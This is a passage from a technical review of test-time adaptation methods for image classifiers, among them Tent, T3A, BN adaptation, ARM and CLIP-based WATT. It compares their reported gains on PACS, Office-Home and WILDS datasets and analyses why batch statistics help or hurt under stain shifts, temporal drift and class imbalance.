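| Tent | 83.9 ± 0.3 | 87.0 ± 0.2 | 62.7 ± 0.2 | 66.9 ± 0.2 |
| SHOT, online | 82.3 ± 0.2 | 84.8 ± 0.5 | 62.8 ± 0.2 | 68.0 ± 0.0 |
| Pseudo-labels, all weights | 72.9 ± 1.0 | 80.1 ± 3.5 | 56.3 ± 2.5 | 61.3 ± 1.5 |
| T3A | 81.4 ± 0.2 | 85.1 ± 0.2 | 63.2 ± 0.4 | 68.2 ± 0.1 |

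Tent beats T3A on PACS by 2.5 points with the smaller network and 1.9 with the larger, while T3A is ahead on Office-Home. Iwasawa and Matsuo write that T3A outperformed all baselines, which is true of the average over the four datasets (68.5% against 68.0% for Tent with ResNet-50) but not of PACS. Tent matched T3A's average when they chose Tent's settings using labeled images from the test domain, so much of T3A's lead may be because it has little to tune.

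The choice of network affects accuracy far more than any of these methods does. Iwasawa and Matsuo ran T3A on ten networks without batch normalization, and it raised accuracy by 0.3 to 1.7 points on PACS and 0.5 to 2.9 on Office-Home. Without adaptation, the same networks ranged from 55.7% to 80.0% on Office-Home. Normalization layers also make a large difference, as the unadapted ResNet-18 scores 55.7% on Office-Home without them and 61.8% with them.

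### Smaller gains than in the independent benchmarks

The T3A paper reports smaller gains for its methods than the two independent benchmarks do. The next table lists its gains over the same unadapted model, in percentage points, beside those from the benchmarks.

| Study and dataset | Source accuracy | BN adaptation | Tent | T3A | SHOT, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, Zhao and colleagues | 60.5% | +11.9 | +16.8 | +8.5 | +21.7 |
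| PACS, T3A paper, ResNet-18 | 79.5% | +3.2 | +4.4 | +1.9 | +2.8 |
| PACS, T3A paper, ResNet-50 | 84.1% | +1.7 | +2.9 | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Office-Home, Zhao and colleagues | 60.8% | −0.4 | +1.6 | +3.5 | +3.7 |
| Office-Home, Yu and colleagues | 59.8% | −0.5 | +1.9 | +4.0 | – |
| Office-Home, T3A paper, ResNet-18 | 61.8% | +0.2 | +0.9 | +1.4 | +1.0 |
| Office-Home, T3A paper, ResNet-50 | 66.9% | −0.5 | 0.0 | +1.3 | +1.1 |

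Across the studies, BN adaptation and Tent help on PACS but do little on Office-Home, where T3A does better than either. The size of the gains varies between studies, most of all on PACS.

Tuning can't explain the disagreement over BN adaptation, which has no settings apart from the batch, or over T3A, for which Zhao and colleagues also used only data from the training domains. The source model is the more likely cause. In *Improved Test-Time Adaptation for Domain Generalization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a ResNet-18 with ordinary training averaged 79.8% on PACS after learning from three domains and 65.0% after learning from one. Zhao and colleagues' source model scored 60.5%, which is consistent with training on one domain. Training on three domains apparently shrinks the gain from adaptation on PACS, as Zhao and colleagues' experiments on corrupted photographs had suggested.

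A higher starting score leaves fewer errors to correct, but this only partly explains the difference in gains. BN adaptation removes 30% of the source model's errors on PACS in Zhao and colleagues' study, compared with 16% and 11% for the two networks in the T3A paper. On Office-Home, the ResNet-18 starts from almost the same accuracy as the models in the independent benchmarks, yet T3A improves it by less than half as much. Another possible reason is that a classifier trained on three styles already has prototypes that suit a fourth reasonably well.

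Tuning probably also contributes for SHOT and Tent. Zhao and colleagues' oracle selection covered up to 50 steps per batch, whereas Iwasawa and Matsuo tried one or three steps and three learning rates for Tent and chose among them without target labels. The source models also differed, so it is impossible to tell how much of SHOT's drop from 21.7 points to 2.8 comes from tuning and how much from the source model.

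### Gains that come from training

In the T3A paper, every method starts from an ordinary trained network. Many later methods also change the training, which makes their gains harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues' Improved Test-Time Adaptation (ITTA) is one such method, but their ablations let readers separate the effects of the training changes from those of test-time adaptation.

ITTA addresses a weakness of TTT: getting better at a side task such as recognizing rotations does not necessarily improve classification. Chen and colleagues therefore learn a suitable side task during training. The network computes features z for an image and a second version z′, made by mixing in the feature statistics of other images. A small subnetwork f_w weights the difference between the two, and the consistency loss is

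L = ‖f_w(z − z′)‖.

During training, when labels are available, ITTA adjusts f_w so that the gradient of the consistency loss points in the same direction as the gradient of the classification loss. At test time, it inserts new layers after each of the network's four blocks and updates only these layers, using the consistency loss, which requires no labels.

Chen and colleagues also used DomainBed, with a ResNet-18 and 60 training runs per test domain. ITTA reached 83.8 ± 0.3% on PACS, compared with 79.8 ± 0.4% for ordinary training.

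| Training and adaptation on PACS | Accuracy | Added |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.8% | |
| With mixed feature statistics | 81.4% | +1.6 |
| With the learned consistency loss as well | 82.8% | +1.4 |
| With updates at test time | 83.8% | +1.0 |

Only a quarter of the lead comes from adaptation. Adaptation also explains little of ITTA's 1.5-point lead over Tent, which reached 82.3%. Tent started from the 81.4% network and gained 0.9 points, while ITTA started from 82.8% and gained 1.0, so nearly all of the difference existed before either method was applied to test images. TTT scored 83.0%, which is 1.6 points above the 81.4% network. Like ITTA, it requires changes to training, and without its score before adaptation, it isn't possible to separate the effect of those changes from the effect of adaptation.

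When Chen and colleagues applied their learned loss to the batch-normalization parameters instead of the new layers, accuracy fell to 82.4%, below the score without adaptation. None of the methods improved accuracy much on the photo domain, where the starting network already reached 94.4%. Chen and colleagues suggest this may be because the network was first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

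Tent's gain of 0.9 points is much smaller than the 4.4 points that Iwasawa and Matsuo found with the same type of network. The augmentation may explain the difference, because it varies the means and variances of the features during training, and Tent replaces these at test time. A network that has learned to tolerate such variation should gain less from having them corrected, though the two studies also differ in other ways.

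ITTA did less well on the other style datasets. It scored 62.0 ± 0.2% on Office-Home, compared with 60.6 ± 0.2% for ordinary training, and 34.9 ± 0.1% on the full DomainNet, compared with 35.3 ± 0.1%. Chen and colleagues give no breakdown for these two datasets, but their table includes MixStyle, the training method from which they took the augmentation. MixStyle scored 59.6% on Office-Home and 33.9% on DomainNet, below ordinary training on both. The augmentation may therefore lower ITTA's accuracy on DomainNet, while the rest of the method recovers part of the loss.

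Chen and colleagues also trained models on single PACS domains. ITTA averaged 68.4% accuracy, compared with 65.0% for ordinary training. Its lead was largest for models trained on photographs, averaging about 7 points, and was 1.4 points for those trained on sketches. These figures again combine the effects of training and adaptation.

### Inherited settings and small leads

Several later papers reuse the T3A protocol. *Test-Time Adaptation via Self-Training with Nearest Neighbor Information* (2022), which introduces TAST, uses T3A's published code, data splits and way of choosing settings. Its rerun of T3A gives 80.8 ± 0.7% on PACS and 63.2 ± 0.5% on Office-Home, close to the original ResNet-18 results of 81.4% and 63.2%, so another group could reproduce T3A's scores. But reusing the protocol also keeps the earlier paper's settings for the baselines, so any method that was badly tuned there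 stays badly tuned.

*Adaptive Domain Generalization via Online Disagreement Minimization* (2022) reports that its method beats T3A by 0.7 points with ordinary training and by 0.5 with CORAL. It also finds that, among the baselines, which include SHOT and a version of Tent, only T3A improves accuracy on every dataset. However, the new method needs a source model with a separate classifier for each training domain, and the baselines ran on models without these classifiers, so the small lead, like ITTA's four points, includes an effect of training.

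Differences this small are also hard to distinguish from chance. *Attention Drift Regularization with Adaptive Initialization for Domain-Robust Visual Recognition* (2026), a study of training methods, measured how much PACS accuracy varies between random seeds with a ResNet-18. The standard deviation was 1.85 points for GroupDRO and 5.52 for Mixup, both common training methods. These two are probably among the less stable methods, since the paper singles them out as the ones whose variation its own technique reduced the most. But even if two methods each vary by only 1.85 points, and each runs three times on separately trained networks, the difference between their averages has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a lead of 0.7 on PACS alone would mean little. The gains in the T3A paper are less affected because they compare the same network before and after adaptation, which cancels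 much of the variation.

Some papers compare adaptation mainly with methods that never use test images. *Class-Invariant Test-Time Augmentation for Domain Generalization* (2025) uses deformed copies of each test image and filters the predictions by confidence. It compares this method on PACS and Office-Home with ordinary training and five other training algorithms, including CORAL and Mixup. The shared training pipeline makes the networks comparable, but outperforming CORAL doesn't show whether the method improves on adaptation methods such as Tent or T3A. *Feature Alignment and Uniformity for Test Time Adaptation* (2023) makes a broader comparison on PACS and DomainNet, which includes other adaptation methods and offline source-free methods as well as training algorithms. It reports that the other adaptation methods improve the baseline less consistently than its own.

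### CLIP and other vision-language models

Recent papers often replace the source model with CLIP, which can classify without any training on PACS or Office-Home. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text. To classify an image, it turns each class name into a sentence such as "a photo of a dog" and compares the image's feature vector z with the vector t_k of each sentence:

p_k = exp(cos(z, t_k)/τ) / Σ_j exp(cos(z, t_j)/τ),

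where τ is a small constant that sharpens the probabilities. The unadapted score is then CLIP's accuracy with these sentences alone, known as its zero-shot accuracy.

Vargas Hakim, Osowiechi and colleagues (2024), in *CLIPArTT*, adapt CLIP because its accuracy, too, drops under domain shift. Their method fine-tunes the normalization layers with pseudo-labels derived from the text. Many of the same researchers went on to develop WATT, which Osowiechi, Noori and colleagues (2024), in *WATT*, base on the observation that different sentence templates produce differently adapted models. WATT works as follows:

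1. CLIP classifies a batch using one of eight templates, among them "a photo of a …" and "art of the …".
2. WATT measures how similar the images in the batch are to one another, and how similar the texts of their predicted classes are. It combines both similarities into soft pseudo-labels.
3. Gradient steps adjust the image encoder's layer-normalization parameters toward these pseudo-labels.
4. After doing this for the different templates, WATT averages the resulting weights, and may repeat the whole cycle.
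5. The averaged model makes the final prediction, using the average text vector of all eight templates.

*CLIPTTA* (2025) reports WATT's accuracy on PACS and Office-Home in percent, without a measure of spread. The paper proposes a newer method and shares two authors with the WATT paper.

| Dataset and domain | CLIP | WATT |
|---|---|---|
| PACS, photo | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| PACS, art | 97.4 | 97.6 |
| PACS, cartoon | 99.1 | 99.2 |
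| PACS, sketch | 88.1 | 88.4 |
| **PACS, average** | **96.1** | **96.2** |
| Office-Home, art | 83.2 | 83.8 |
| Office-Home, clipart | 68.0 | 69.0 |
| Office-Home, product | 89.1 | 90.0 |
| Office-Home, real | 89.8 | 90.5 |
| **Office-Home, average** | **82.5** | **83.4** |

The improvement is roughly 20 more correct images out of 9,991 on PACS and about 130 out of 15,588 on Office-Home. In the same paper, WATT gains 3.0 points on ordinary CIFAR photographs. A CLIP-based model has almost no room to improve on PACS, except on the sketches. Unadapted CLIP scores 9 points higher than the T3A paper's result for ResNet-50 with Tent, so a table that mixed CLIP-based and ResNet-based methods would mostly compare their starting models.

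Part of WATT's small gain may also come from the wording of the text. Osowiechi and colleagues found that using the average of eight templates for the final prediction, instead of a single template, added 0.1 to 0.6 points on the CIFAR datasets. Averaged templates can also be used with an unadapted CLIP, so if the baseline used only one template, the gain attributed to adaptation would include an improvement that needs no adaptation. On PACS, an effect of that size could account for the whole gain.

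Larger gains appear in the literature. *COLA* reports an average of 87.0% on DomainNet126. It also reports surpassing "CLIP and other SOTA methods" by 3.4 points with a convolutional network and 2.2 with a vision transformer. This comparison does not distinguish a gain over unadapted CLIP from a lead over the best competing method. These would be quite different results, especially since *COLA* also states that CLIP falls short of the methods designed for adaptation.

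Settings also differ between these papers. Osowiechi and colleagues used batches of 128 and one learning rate for nearly all datasets, with a lower one for a set of 3D renderings whose shift they considered larger. *BATCLIP* (2024) uses the same batch size and leaves Tent and WATT at the settings from the WATT paper, but gives its own method a different learning rate on each dataset (0.0005 on Office-Home, 0.001 on PACS and 0.005 on VLCS). This may put Tent and WATT at a disadvantage. The extent depends on how sensitive they are to the learning rate and on whether test labels were used to choose the new rates.

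The batch affects WATT directly because its pseudo-labels depend on similarities within the batch. On CIFAR-10-C, unadapted CLIP scores 59.2%, while WATT reaches 61.3% with single images, 63.9% with batches of 8 and 73.8% with batches of 128. A batch of 128 holds about 13 images per class on CIFAR-10-C and 18 on PACS, but only two on Office-Home. If WATT needs several images of a class to benefit from their similarity, it would benefit little on Office-Home. Nobody has tested this explanation on Office-Home.

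*Semantic Anchor Transport* (2024), which proposes a competing method, criticizes WATT for the computation it requires and for its two additional settings: the number of steps per template and the number of averaging cycles. Too many steps can make the model overfit to wrong pseudo-labels, and too few leave it under-adapted. The runtime should grow in proportion to the number of cycles, since each cycle repeats the same work, although the paper describes the growth as exponential. Even so, eight templates with two steps each and five cycles would require 80 updates for every batch.

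### What newer methods were designed to repair

*Bag of Tricks for Fully Test-Time Adaptation* (Mounsaveng, Chiaroni and colleagues, 2023) describes most recent methods as attempts to solve particular problems with Tent, such as small batches, uneven classes and unreliable predictions, so average accuracy on PACS may not have been their main concern. In the paper's tests of small batches on ImageNet-C, with a network that uses batch normalization, Tent was stable down to batches of about 32 images, but its accuracy fell to 5.5% with two images and 0.1% with one. Batch renormalization, which combines the statistics of the current batch with running averages over earlier test batches, prevented the complete collapse.

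Results from large, well-mixed batches can't show such an improvement. WATT's 2-point gain with single images may also matter more to some users than its larger gain with 128, since BN adaptation gets almost no statistics from a single image. T3A has a similar advantage because it makes no gradient updates, which can reduce accuracy. Training all weights on pseudo-labels lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy on PACS from 84.1% to 80.1%, with a standard error of 3.5 points.

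This argument justifies developing the methods, but it needs experiments that reproduce the fault. Mounsaveng and colleagues point out that papers usually introduce several techniques together, making it hard to tell which one helps. They tested the techniques separately, mainly on corrupted photographs. A comparable test on PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet would vary the batch size and class mixture while using the same source model throughout.

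## Measurements on wildlife, satellite and other WILDS data

Models trained on WILDS datasets do much worse in some test domains than on their training data, so adaptation has a lot of room to improve them. *WILDS ICML*, a slide presentation of the benchmark, reports that an iWildCam model with ordinary training has a macro F1 of 47.0% on its training cameras and 31.0% on new ones. Performance on FMoW also differs greatly between the Americas and Africa. In published tests, adaptation gains about 20 points on tissue slides from a new hospital, but in most tests on wildlife and satellite images it gains nothing, and some methods make the model much worse.

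### Three sets of measurements

In *Few-Shot Adaptation of Pre-Trained Networks for Domain Shift*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) tested BN adaptation and Tent on PACS, Camelyon17 and iWildCam. They compared both with their own method, which learns from a few labeled images of the new domain. For the WILDS datasets they used networks published by the WILDS team, ten for Camelyon17 and three for iWildCam. For PACS they trained a ResNet-18 on three domains at a time, with five random seeds. They ran Tent with batches of 128 and a learning rate of 0.001, once using stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum and once using Adam.

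The second set concerns adaptive risk minimization (ARM), which *Adaptive Risk Minimization* (2020) introduced to prepare a network during training for later adaptation. In the simplest version, ARM-BN, each training batch comes from a single domain, and the network normalizes test batches with their own statistics. The ARM scores on WILDS come from a comparison by Wu and colleagues, who took scores from the benchmark's public leaderboard or ran the officially released models with default settings.

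*Temporal Test-Time Adaptation with State-Space Models* (Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick, 2024) measured how BN adaptation and Tent affect an ordinary network on satellite images, which neither of the earlier sets shows. It used FMoW-Time, a version of FMoW from the Wild-Time benchmark. FMoW-Time has 141,696 images, with those from 2002–2012 used for training and those from 2013–2017 for testing.

The table gives the ordinarily trained model's score and the change from each method, in percentage points except for PovertyMap. The ± figures are standard deviations over training runs, and in the last three columns they refer to the adapted model's score.

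| Dataset and metric | Source model | BN adaptation | Tent | ARM-BN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, accuracy | 78.8 ± 0.7 | +2.3 ± 0.2 | SGD +2.6 ± 0.2; Adam +4.6 ± 0.3 | – |
| Camelyon17, accuracy | 70.3 ± 6.4 | +19.6 ± 1.5 | SGD +21.1 ± 0.9; Adam −6.2 ± 12.2 | +16.9 ± 0.9 |
| RxRx1, accuracy | 29.9 ± 0.4 | – | – | +1.3 ± 0.1 |
| iWildCam, macro F1 | 31.0 ± 1.3 | −0.5 ± 0.4 | SGD −1.1 ± 0.4; Adam −12.7 ± 0.4 | −7.3 ± 2.7 |
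| FMoW, worst region | 32.3 ± 1.25 | – | – | −7.7 ± 0.04 |
| FMoW, average accuracy | 53.0 ± 0.55 | – | – | −11.0 ± 0.21 |
| FMoW-Time, accuracy | 68.9 ± 0.2 | −1.3 ± 0.4 | −1.1 ± 0.5 | – |
| PovertyMap, worst-case correlation | 0.45 ± 0.06 | – | not applicable | +0.04 ± 0.21 |
| PovertyMap, overall correlation | 0.78 ± 0.04 | – | not applicable | +0.06 ± 0.05 |

A dash means that none of these studies made the measurement. The most serious gap is worst-region accuracy on FMoW, where the only adaptation scores are from ARM. ARM changes training as well as testing, so its scores don't show how adaptation would affect an existing model. FMoW-Time is the closest substitute, but its scores are plain accuracy and don't show whether accuracy in the weakest region rises or falls. RxRx1 and PovertyMap have the same gap for BN adaptation.

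The gains on PACS are close to those Iwasawa and Matsuo measured with the same type of network, which makes them a useful check on the other results. BN adaptation helps most on paintings (+4.6) and cartoons (+4.0), and adds at most half a point on photos and sketches. Zhang and colleagues also adapted networks trained with MixStyle. These score 83.1% before adaptation, and BN adaptation adds only 1.2 points and Tent with Adam 3.3, which fits Tent's small gain after similar training in the ITTA paper.

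### Tissue from a new hospital

On Camelyon17, BN adaptation raises accuracy from 70.3% to 89.9%, a gain as large as those on artificially corrupted images. Zhang and colleagues conclude that using new statistics is effective against the shift in this dataset. Laboratories stain tissue with dyes of different strength and shade to make it visible under a microscope. BN adaptation probably works well here because the difference in staining affects every patch from a hospital in much the same way.

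Suppose that the new stain changes a channel's values from z to az + b, with a > 0. The channel's mean then changes from μ to aμ + b, and its standard deviation from σ to aσ. If the layer standardizes with these new values, the result is

(az + b − (aμ + b)) / (aσ) = (z − μ) / σ,

which is exactly what the old stain would have produced. The effect of the stain has disappeared. With the stored statistics, the layer would compute (az + b − μ)/σ instead and pass the same distortion on for every patch.

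Real stains fit this only approximately, because the red, green and blue values may change by different amounts and the network's filters mix them. But Camelyon17 also meets the other condition for good batch statistics, because it has only two classes, which are balanced. A well-mixed batch of 128 has about 64 patches with tumor and 64 without, so the mean and spread of a channel vary little with the content of the batch.

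Two further experiments by Zhang and colleagues support this explanation. In one, they computed the new statistics once, from a few patches split equally between the two classes, and then kept the statistics fixed. Accuracy was 72.9 ± 14.3% with two patches, 87.8 ± 5.4% with ten and 90.2 ± 1.4% with twenty. Twenty patches were thus enough to match continuous BN adaptation, as expected if all the hospital's images share one simple distortion.

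In the other experiment, they left the statistics alone and retrained the final classifier on the same twenty patches, this time using the labels. Accuracy stayed at 70.5%. The damage must therefore occur mostly before the classifier, where correcting the means and variances can repair it but retraining the last layer with labels can't.

The spread between training runs also shrinks, from 6.4 points to 1.5, so the weaker networks must generally have gained more. The ten networks seem to differ mainly in how much accuracy they lose on the new stain, and much less in how well they recognize tumors once the stain is corrected.

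### Wildlife pictures from new cameras

On iWildCam, BN adaptation lowers macro F1 from 31.0% to 30.5%, and Tent with SGD lowers it to 29.9%. Zhang and colleagues write that all test-time adaptation methods degrade performance on this dataset. The evidence for these two is weak, since the losses are smaller than the source model's 1.3-point spread over three training runs. But neither method shows any sign of a gain, although the source model scores 16 points lower on new cameras than on old ones, which leaves room for improvement.

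The effect on iWildCam may be small partly because test batches mix cameras. Zhang and colleagues treat the dataset as having two domains, the training cameras and the test cameras, so a batch probably contains pictures from several of the 48 test cameras. Its statistics then average over those cameras instead of describing any one of them. The stored statistics are also an average over many cameras, so replacing them would change little. In Camelyon17, the whole test set comes from one hospital, so there is one distortion to correct.

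Only 102 of the 182 classes occur in the test set, and only 87 have at least five images. A batch of 128 images can't represent so many classes, and its class proportions differ from those of the training data even when the images arrive in random order.

The few-shot method of Zhang and colleagues, given one labeled image per class, reached 31.8 ± 1.0% on iWildCam, a gain well within the spread between runs. On PACS, the same method with one image per class added 2.8 points. The method recombines normalization statistics, so its small gain on iWildCam suggests that using the same statistics for all the new cameras cannot correct much of this shift, even when labels guide how the statistics are combined.

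A second experiment suggests that new statistics can do much more harm. Wu and colleagues treated each iWildCam camera as a separate domain, and Tent reached an accuracy of only 33.3% when it adapted the whole batch-normalization layer. When it kept the stored means and variances and adapted only the affine parameters, it reached 75.9%, with a macro F1 of 36.4%. Wu and colleagues do not specify the starting network, so neither score can count as a gain or a loss over the 31.0% model, but the gap between the two scores is still large. A batch from a single camera may contain one species in front of one background, and its statistics would then remove the features that identify the animal.

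### Tent with SGD and with Adam

Tent's results depend heavily on the optimizer. Adam is 2.0 points better than SGD on PACS, but 27.3 points worse on Camelyon17 and 11.6 points worse on iWildCam. On VisDA, where a network trained on rendered 3D models classifies real photographs, Adam is 39.2 points worse. Zhang and colleagues point out that this makes Tent hard to use in practice, because the better optimizer depends on the dataset. Without labels, a user can't tell which optimizer is better.

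Both optimizers ran at a nominal learning rate of 0.001, but Adam probably changed the network much faster than SGD. SGD moves a parameter in proportion to its gradient. Adam divides its step by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so a parameter can move by roughly the full learning rate even when its gradient is tiny.

The length of the test stream may also matter. A PACS domain fills between 14 and 31 batches of 128 images, while Camelyon17 averages about 91,000 patches per hospital, or over 700 batches. Fast changes to the network may help in a run of 20 steps but make it worse over hundreds. Running Adam with a lower learning rate, or stopping it after 20 batches, would test this.

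Tent's accuracy on Camelyon17 averages 64.1% but varies widely across the ten networks, with a standard deviation of 12.2 points. A network that labeled every patch "tumor" would score about 50% on this balanced dataset. The figures are consistent with some runs collapsing or nearly collapsing while others improved, though the average alone is not enough to confirm this. With SGD the standard deviation is 0.9 points, so the optimizer affects Tent's reliability as well as its accuracy.

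### Training a network to use batch statistics

ARM starts from the idea that a network will adapt better if it has practiced adapting. As *Adaptive Risk Minimization* describes it, each training step works as follows:

1. The algorithm picks a training domain at random and draws a batch of labeled images from it.
2. It adapts the network to these images without using their labels.
3. The adapted network classifies the same images, and the labels now serve to compute the classification loss.
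4. The algorithm changes the original parameters so that this loss, measured after adaptation, becomes smaller.

ARM-BN adapts by computing the means and variances of the batch. Ordinary training does this too, but with batches that mix all the domains. ARM-BN changes training only by drawing each batch from one domain, which lets the network learn features that remain useful after that domain's statistics are removed. Two other versions use extra networks. ARM-CML (contextual meta-learning) summarizes the batch in a vector and gives it to the classifier as an extra input, and ARM-LL (learned loss) learns a loss function that works without labels and takes gradient steps on it.

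The paper's own experiments separate the effect of this training from that of BN adaptation. On FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters sorted by writer, ordinary training averages 80.1% on new writers, BN adaptation raises this to 81.1% and ARM-BN reaches 85.7%, so the training accounts for 4.6 of the 5.6 points gained. On a version of CIFAR-10-C with some corruptions in the training data, the three scores are 69.8%, 79.4% and 80.9%, and BN adaptation accounts for 9.6 of the 11.1 points gained. The researchers chose their four datasets because adaptation could potentially help on them, so these results are weak evidence of how often ARM would help elsewhere.

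In the scores Wu and colleagues list, ARM-BN improves on ordinary training for three of the five WILDS image datasets. The largest gain is on Camelyon17, and the overall correlation on PovertyMap rises from 0.78 to 0.84. PovertyMap's main metric, the worst-case correlation, rises only from 0.45 to 0.49, with a standard deviation of 0.21, so the improvement could be due to chance. ARM-BN can run on this regression task, unlike Tent, because it only recomputes statistics.

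The gain on RxRx1 is small but exceeds the spread between runs (31.2 ± 0.1% against 29.9 ± 0.4%). The shift in this dataset comes from differences between experiments, such as small variations in how the laboratory prepared the cells. Like a stain, these may affect all images from one experiment in a similar way. The batch statistics are useful even though no ordinary batch could include all 1,139 treatments. This is probably because cells under different treatments look much alike, so the mean and spread depend little on which treatments a batch contains. If so, a large number of classes would harm BN adaptation only where the classes differ in those statistics.

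The other two versions of ARM, ARM-CML and ARM-LL, reach only 17.3% and 24.3% on RxRx1, so the gain comes from the normalization and not from ARM training in general. But on Camelyon17 both reach 84.2%, not far below the 87.2% of ARM-BN.

Even on Camelyon17, ARM-BN's special training seems unnecessary. An ordinary network with BN adaptation reaches 89.9%, 2.7 points more than ARM-BN. The source score is 70.3 ± 6.4% in both comparisons. The difference is larger on iWildCam, where BN adaptation reaches a macro F1 of 30.5% and ARM-BN reaches 23.7%.

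This loss on iWildCam may arise because training on one camera at a time produced a worse network, or because the single-camera test batches that ARM is also designed for are less suitable. Comparing an ordinary network with ARM-BN on the same single-camera batches would distinguish the two explanations. Accuracy drops by only 1.3 points while macro F1 drops by 7.3, so the loss falls mainly on rare species.

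Wu and colleagues instead suggest that the network may learn to fit single batches rather than whole domains, because ARM adapts to a batch and then measures the loss on that same batch. This could contribute, but the procedure is the same on Camelyon17 and RxRx1, where ARM-BN works, so some property of the datasets must also matter.

All three versions of ARM do worse than ordinary training on FMoW. Worst-region accuracy is 32.3% with ordinary training, compared with 27.2% for ARM-CML, 24.6% for ARM-BN and 22.1% for ARM-LL. Average accuracy falls from 53.0% to between 42.0% and 45.7%. ARM-CML and ARM-LL add their own forms of adaptation, so batch normalization can't be the whole cause of the drop. Training that draws each batch from one domain may suit this dataset badly, perhaps because some combinations of year and region have few images.

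### Satellite images ordered by year

Schirmer and colleagues tested seven existing methods on FMoW-Time using ordinarily trained networks, which separates the effect of adaptation from that of special training. They used three training seeds and reported each method's best result from a search over its settings. Unless the search avoided the test labels, the scores are upper bounds, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain weak results.

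The images arrived year by year, either shuffled, so that each batch had a nearly even mix of classes, or sorted by class, which is an extreme case of label shift. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the methods and includes two more datasets from the same study. Yearbook, also part of Wild-Time, consists of American high-school portraits from 1930 to 2013, which the model classifies by gender. EVIS consists of web images of ten kinds of electronic products and vehicles from 2009 to 2020.

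| Method | FMoW-Time, shuffled | FMoW-Time, by class | Yearbook, shuffled | EVIS, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 68.9 | 68.9 | 81.3 | 56.6 |
| BN adaptation | 67.6 | 10.1 | 84.5 | 45.7 |
| Tent | 67.9 | 10.2 | 84.5 | 45.7 |
| SHOT | 68.0 | 10.1 | 85.2 | 45.9 |
| T3A | 66.8 | 66.8 | 83.5 | 57.6 |
| LAME | 68.3 | 83.1 | 81.6 | 56.7 |
| STAD | 68.9 | 86.3 | 85.5 | 56.7 |

LAME leaves the network unchanged and corrects its predictions within each batch. STAD, the method the paper proposes, moves the class prototypes as T3A does, but uses a statistical model of how they drift from one time step to the next.

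No method improves on the source model when the FMoW-Time images are shuffled. BN adaptation and Tent lose about 1 to 1.5 points, which is more than the spread between runs. T3A loses the most, although it was the best online method on Office-Home and DomainNet126 in Yu and colleagues' benchmark. The BN adaptation implementation appears sound, since it raises accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by 12 points in the same study. Uneven classes are also unlikely to explain the losses, because the shuffled batches were nearly balanced.

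Schirmer and colleagues argue that changes over time differ in kind from corruptions. Noise or blur hides information that is still partly there, whereas economic growth changes what is on the ground. If a new shopping center has a different layout from older ones, correcting brightness or contrast will not make it look like them. This is plausible, but the study does not measure how much of the shift comes from construction and how much from cameras or seasons.

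There may also be little accuracy to recover. In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) tracked the average error of adapted models on FMoW-Time and other datasets. On FMoW-Time, the error rose steadily but never exceeded the error on training-period data by more than five points plus a statistical margin, and they class the shift as benign. In the 2024 study, the adapted models were about as accurate as the source model, so the source model probably loses little accuracy over these years too.

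The gap between regions is far larger in the WILDS version, at 23 points between the Americas and Africa, so the FMoW-Time results don't show whether BN adaptation would help in Africa. They suggest that the 11-point drop in average accuracy under ARM-BN comes mostly from the training, since BN adaptation lowers an ordinary network's accuracy by only 1.3 points. This comparison is rough because the two experiments also use different test years and batches.

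When the images arrive sorted by class, the accuracy of BN adaptation and the methods that build on it falls to about 10%. Standardizing a batch full of airports with its own statistics removes much of what distinguishes an airport from a farm. LAME and STAD gain 14 and 17 points from the same order because they can exploit the fact that neighboring images share a label. These gains vanish when the stream is shuffled. Real satellite images would rarely arrive in either order.

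Batch size also affects accuracy. Schirmer and colleagues tried twelve sizes between 1 and 2,048, and with the smallest batches, the accuracy of methods that adapt the feature extractor fell nearly to chance on FMoW-Time. Tent, SHOT and others ran out of memory with the largest batches.

On Yearbook, BN adaptation gains 3.2 points. The size of this gain is uncertain because the source scores vary by 4.2 points between runs, but all the methods in the study at least match the source model. The photographic style of portraits changes over the decades, and new batch normalization statistics may correct for this, as with the stain differences in Camelyon17.

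The results on EVIS are harder to explain. BN adaptation lowers accuracy by 10.9 points, far more than on FMoW-Time, even though EVIS has only ten classes and its images arrive shuffled. Product designs change quickly, which might explain why adaptation does not help, but not why it lowers accuracy so much. T3A and STAD, which keep the stored BN statistics, stay at or slightly above the source model's 56.6%, so the harm must come from changes to the feature extractor. Tent and SHOT score almost the same as BN adaptation alone, which suggests that the new statistics cause the drop, not the gradient steps.

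## Experiments on class imbalance

The uneven and changing mix of species at wildlife cameras might explain why BN adaptation and Tent gain nothing on iWildCam. Class imbalance differs from label shift. A test set with 90% deer is imbalanced, but there is no label shift if the training set also had 90% deer. Several groups have deliberately varied the class frequencies of a test set, so their results isolate the effect of this factor.

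### How class frequencies enter the batch statistics

The mean of a channel over a batch is a weighted average,

μ = Σ π_c μ_c,

where π_c is the share of class c in the batch and μ_c is the channel's mean over images of that class. A new drawing style changes the μ_c, and a new mixture of classes changes the π_c. BN adaptation subtracts μ in both cases, so it "corrects" a change in class frequencies as if it were a change in style.

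Suppose one feature is normally distributed in each class, with a mean of 2 for images of class A, a mean of 0 for class B, and a spread of 0.5 in both. The classifier assigns an image to A if the feature's normalized value is above 0, so the threshold is always the batch mean.

| Classes in the batch (A:B) | Position of the split | A missed | B missed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 1.0 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 97.7% |
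| 90:10 | 1.8 | 34% | 0.02% | 69% |

No image changed between the two rows. If the network had kept a stored mean of 1 from balanced training data, its accuracy would be 97.7% in both cases.

The extra errors are all on images of the common class, A, but they also lower the F1 score of the rare class, B, which affects metrics such as macro F1. The model recognizes almost every image of B, but it mislabels so many images of A as B that the F1 score of B drops from 0.90 with the stored mean to 0.39.

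Zhang and colleagues observed this effect in a real network. They drew two sets of images from VisDA's training domain, one with equal class proportions and one with the original proportions, such as 11.4% motorcycles and 4.8% bicycles, so there was no domain shift to correct. After they standardized each set with its own statistics, images of people still split into two clusters, one for each set. They also cite earlier work which found that feature statistics differ mainly between domains in a network's early layers and mainly between classes in its later ones. The later layers should therefore be the most sensitive to the class mixture.

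### A controlled test on PACS

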